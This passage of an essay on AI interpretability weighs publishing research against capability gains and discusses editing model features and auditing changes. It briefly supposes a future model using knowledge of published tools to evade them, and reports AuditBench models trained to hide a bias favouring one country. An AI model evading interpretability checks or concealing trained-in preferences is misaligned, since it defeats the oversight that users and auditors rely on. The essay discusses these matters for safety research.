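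Another commenter argued that interpretability had done just as little for safety, and that people working on making models more capable would probably make more use of any new insight, because there are more of them and their work is easier. Someone questioned this prediction in a reply. If developers already have many ways to improve their models, one more may hardly matter, whereas safety researchers with no good method could gain a lot from one that works.

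H3 also prompted Chan and Marius Hobbhahn to consider whether researchers should publish this kind of work. They concluded that researchers should decide case by case, based on how much a result helps safety compared with capabilities. They suggested showing results with high capability potential to a few trusted people first and publishing the rest widely. A few publication decisions probably account for most of the harm or benefit, so five harmless papers don't show that a sixth, more important one will be harmless.

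Hobbhahn has also argued that interpretability has a "defender's advantage", an idea from biosecurity. Research on better ventilation protects people from diseases without helping anyone make one, while research on making viruses more dangerous mainly helps attackers. By Hobbhahn's argument, broad methods for understanding models should do more for safety than for capabilities, partly because developers have made most of their progress through trial and error and larger models, without understanding the details. But unlike ventilation, which doesn't help a virus spread, a good account of why a model fails at something can help a developer make it more capable. A future model could also learn about published tools from its training data and use that knowledge to evade them.

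Secrecy also has disadvantages. One reply to *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous* compares interpretability tools to PyTorch, which became useful because thousands of people used it, complained and made small changes. The commenter would accept capabilities arriving six months earlier in exchange for a world where everyone can easily look inside their models. The history of these tools supports at least the comparison with PyTorch, since outsiders found faults in circuit searches, SAEs and NLAs that might have gone unnoticed in a closed network.

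The case for publishing most work therefore seems stronger so far, though it may weaken as the tools improve. Goodfire's staff have used Silico to remove half the weights from some models without losing performance, which makes those models cheaper to run. This is a modest example of a tool for understanding models that also improves them, as Soares expected. Developers could settle much of the dispute by disclosing which of their improvements came from interpretability research, but they have commercial reasons not to.

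### What counts as a correction?

People can use the same tool to remove a model's errors or to instil a preference in it. Contrary Research describes a demonstration of Ember in which a user turns down features for fame and celebrities' relationships. The altered model still recognises Brad Pitt, but describes him only as "a very interesting character" or someone who "designs and creates things". This might protect people's privacy, but the same mathematical operation applied to a politician would hide facts that voters need.

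People can check some corrections, such as which city a landmark is in, against evidence. Others involve judgements about values, such as how cautious a medical model should be or how a model should describe a disputed border. Moller points out that explaining how a system reached a decision doesn't show that the decision was right, and the same applies to explaining how someone changed the system.

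At the moment, whoever controls the weights usually decides who gains an advantage. For a closed model this is the developer, and for an open-weight model it is anyone who downloads and modifies it. Toolmakers also have some influence. According to Goodfire's *Our approach to safety*, the company has removed features related to dangerous content, explicit material and malicious behaviour from its tool, and decides which safety researchers may study them. This is a sensible precaution against misuse, but it lets a private company choose who can investigate some of the most important features.

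Users can't easily tell when a developer has changed a model's preferences. AuditBench included models that subtly favoured one country's interests and had been trained to conceal it, and auditors often failed to identify such hidden behaviours. A record of deliberate changes would help, especially if it included who requested each change, why, and what else it affected. OpenAI has agreed to show Apollo its records of interventions during training, so one outside group will see some of these decisions. Apollo can publish its conclusions, subject to OpenAI's redaction requests.
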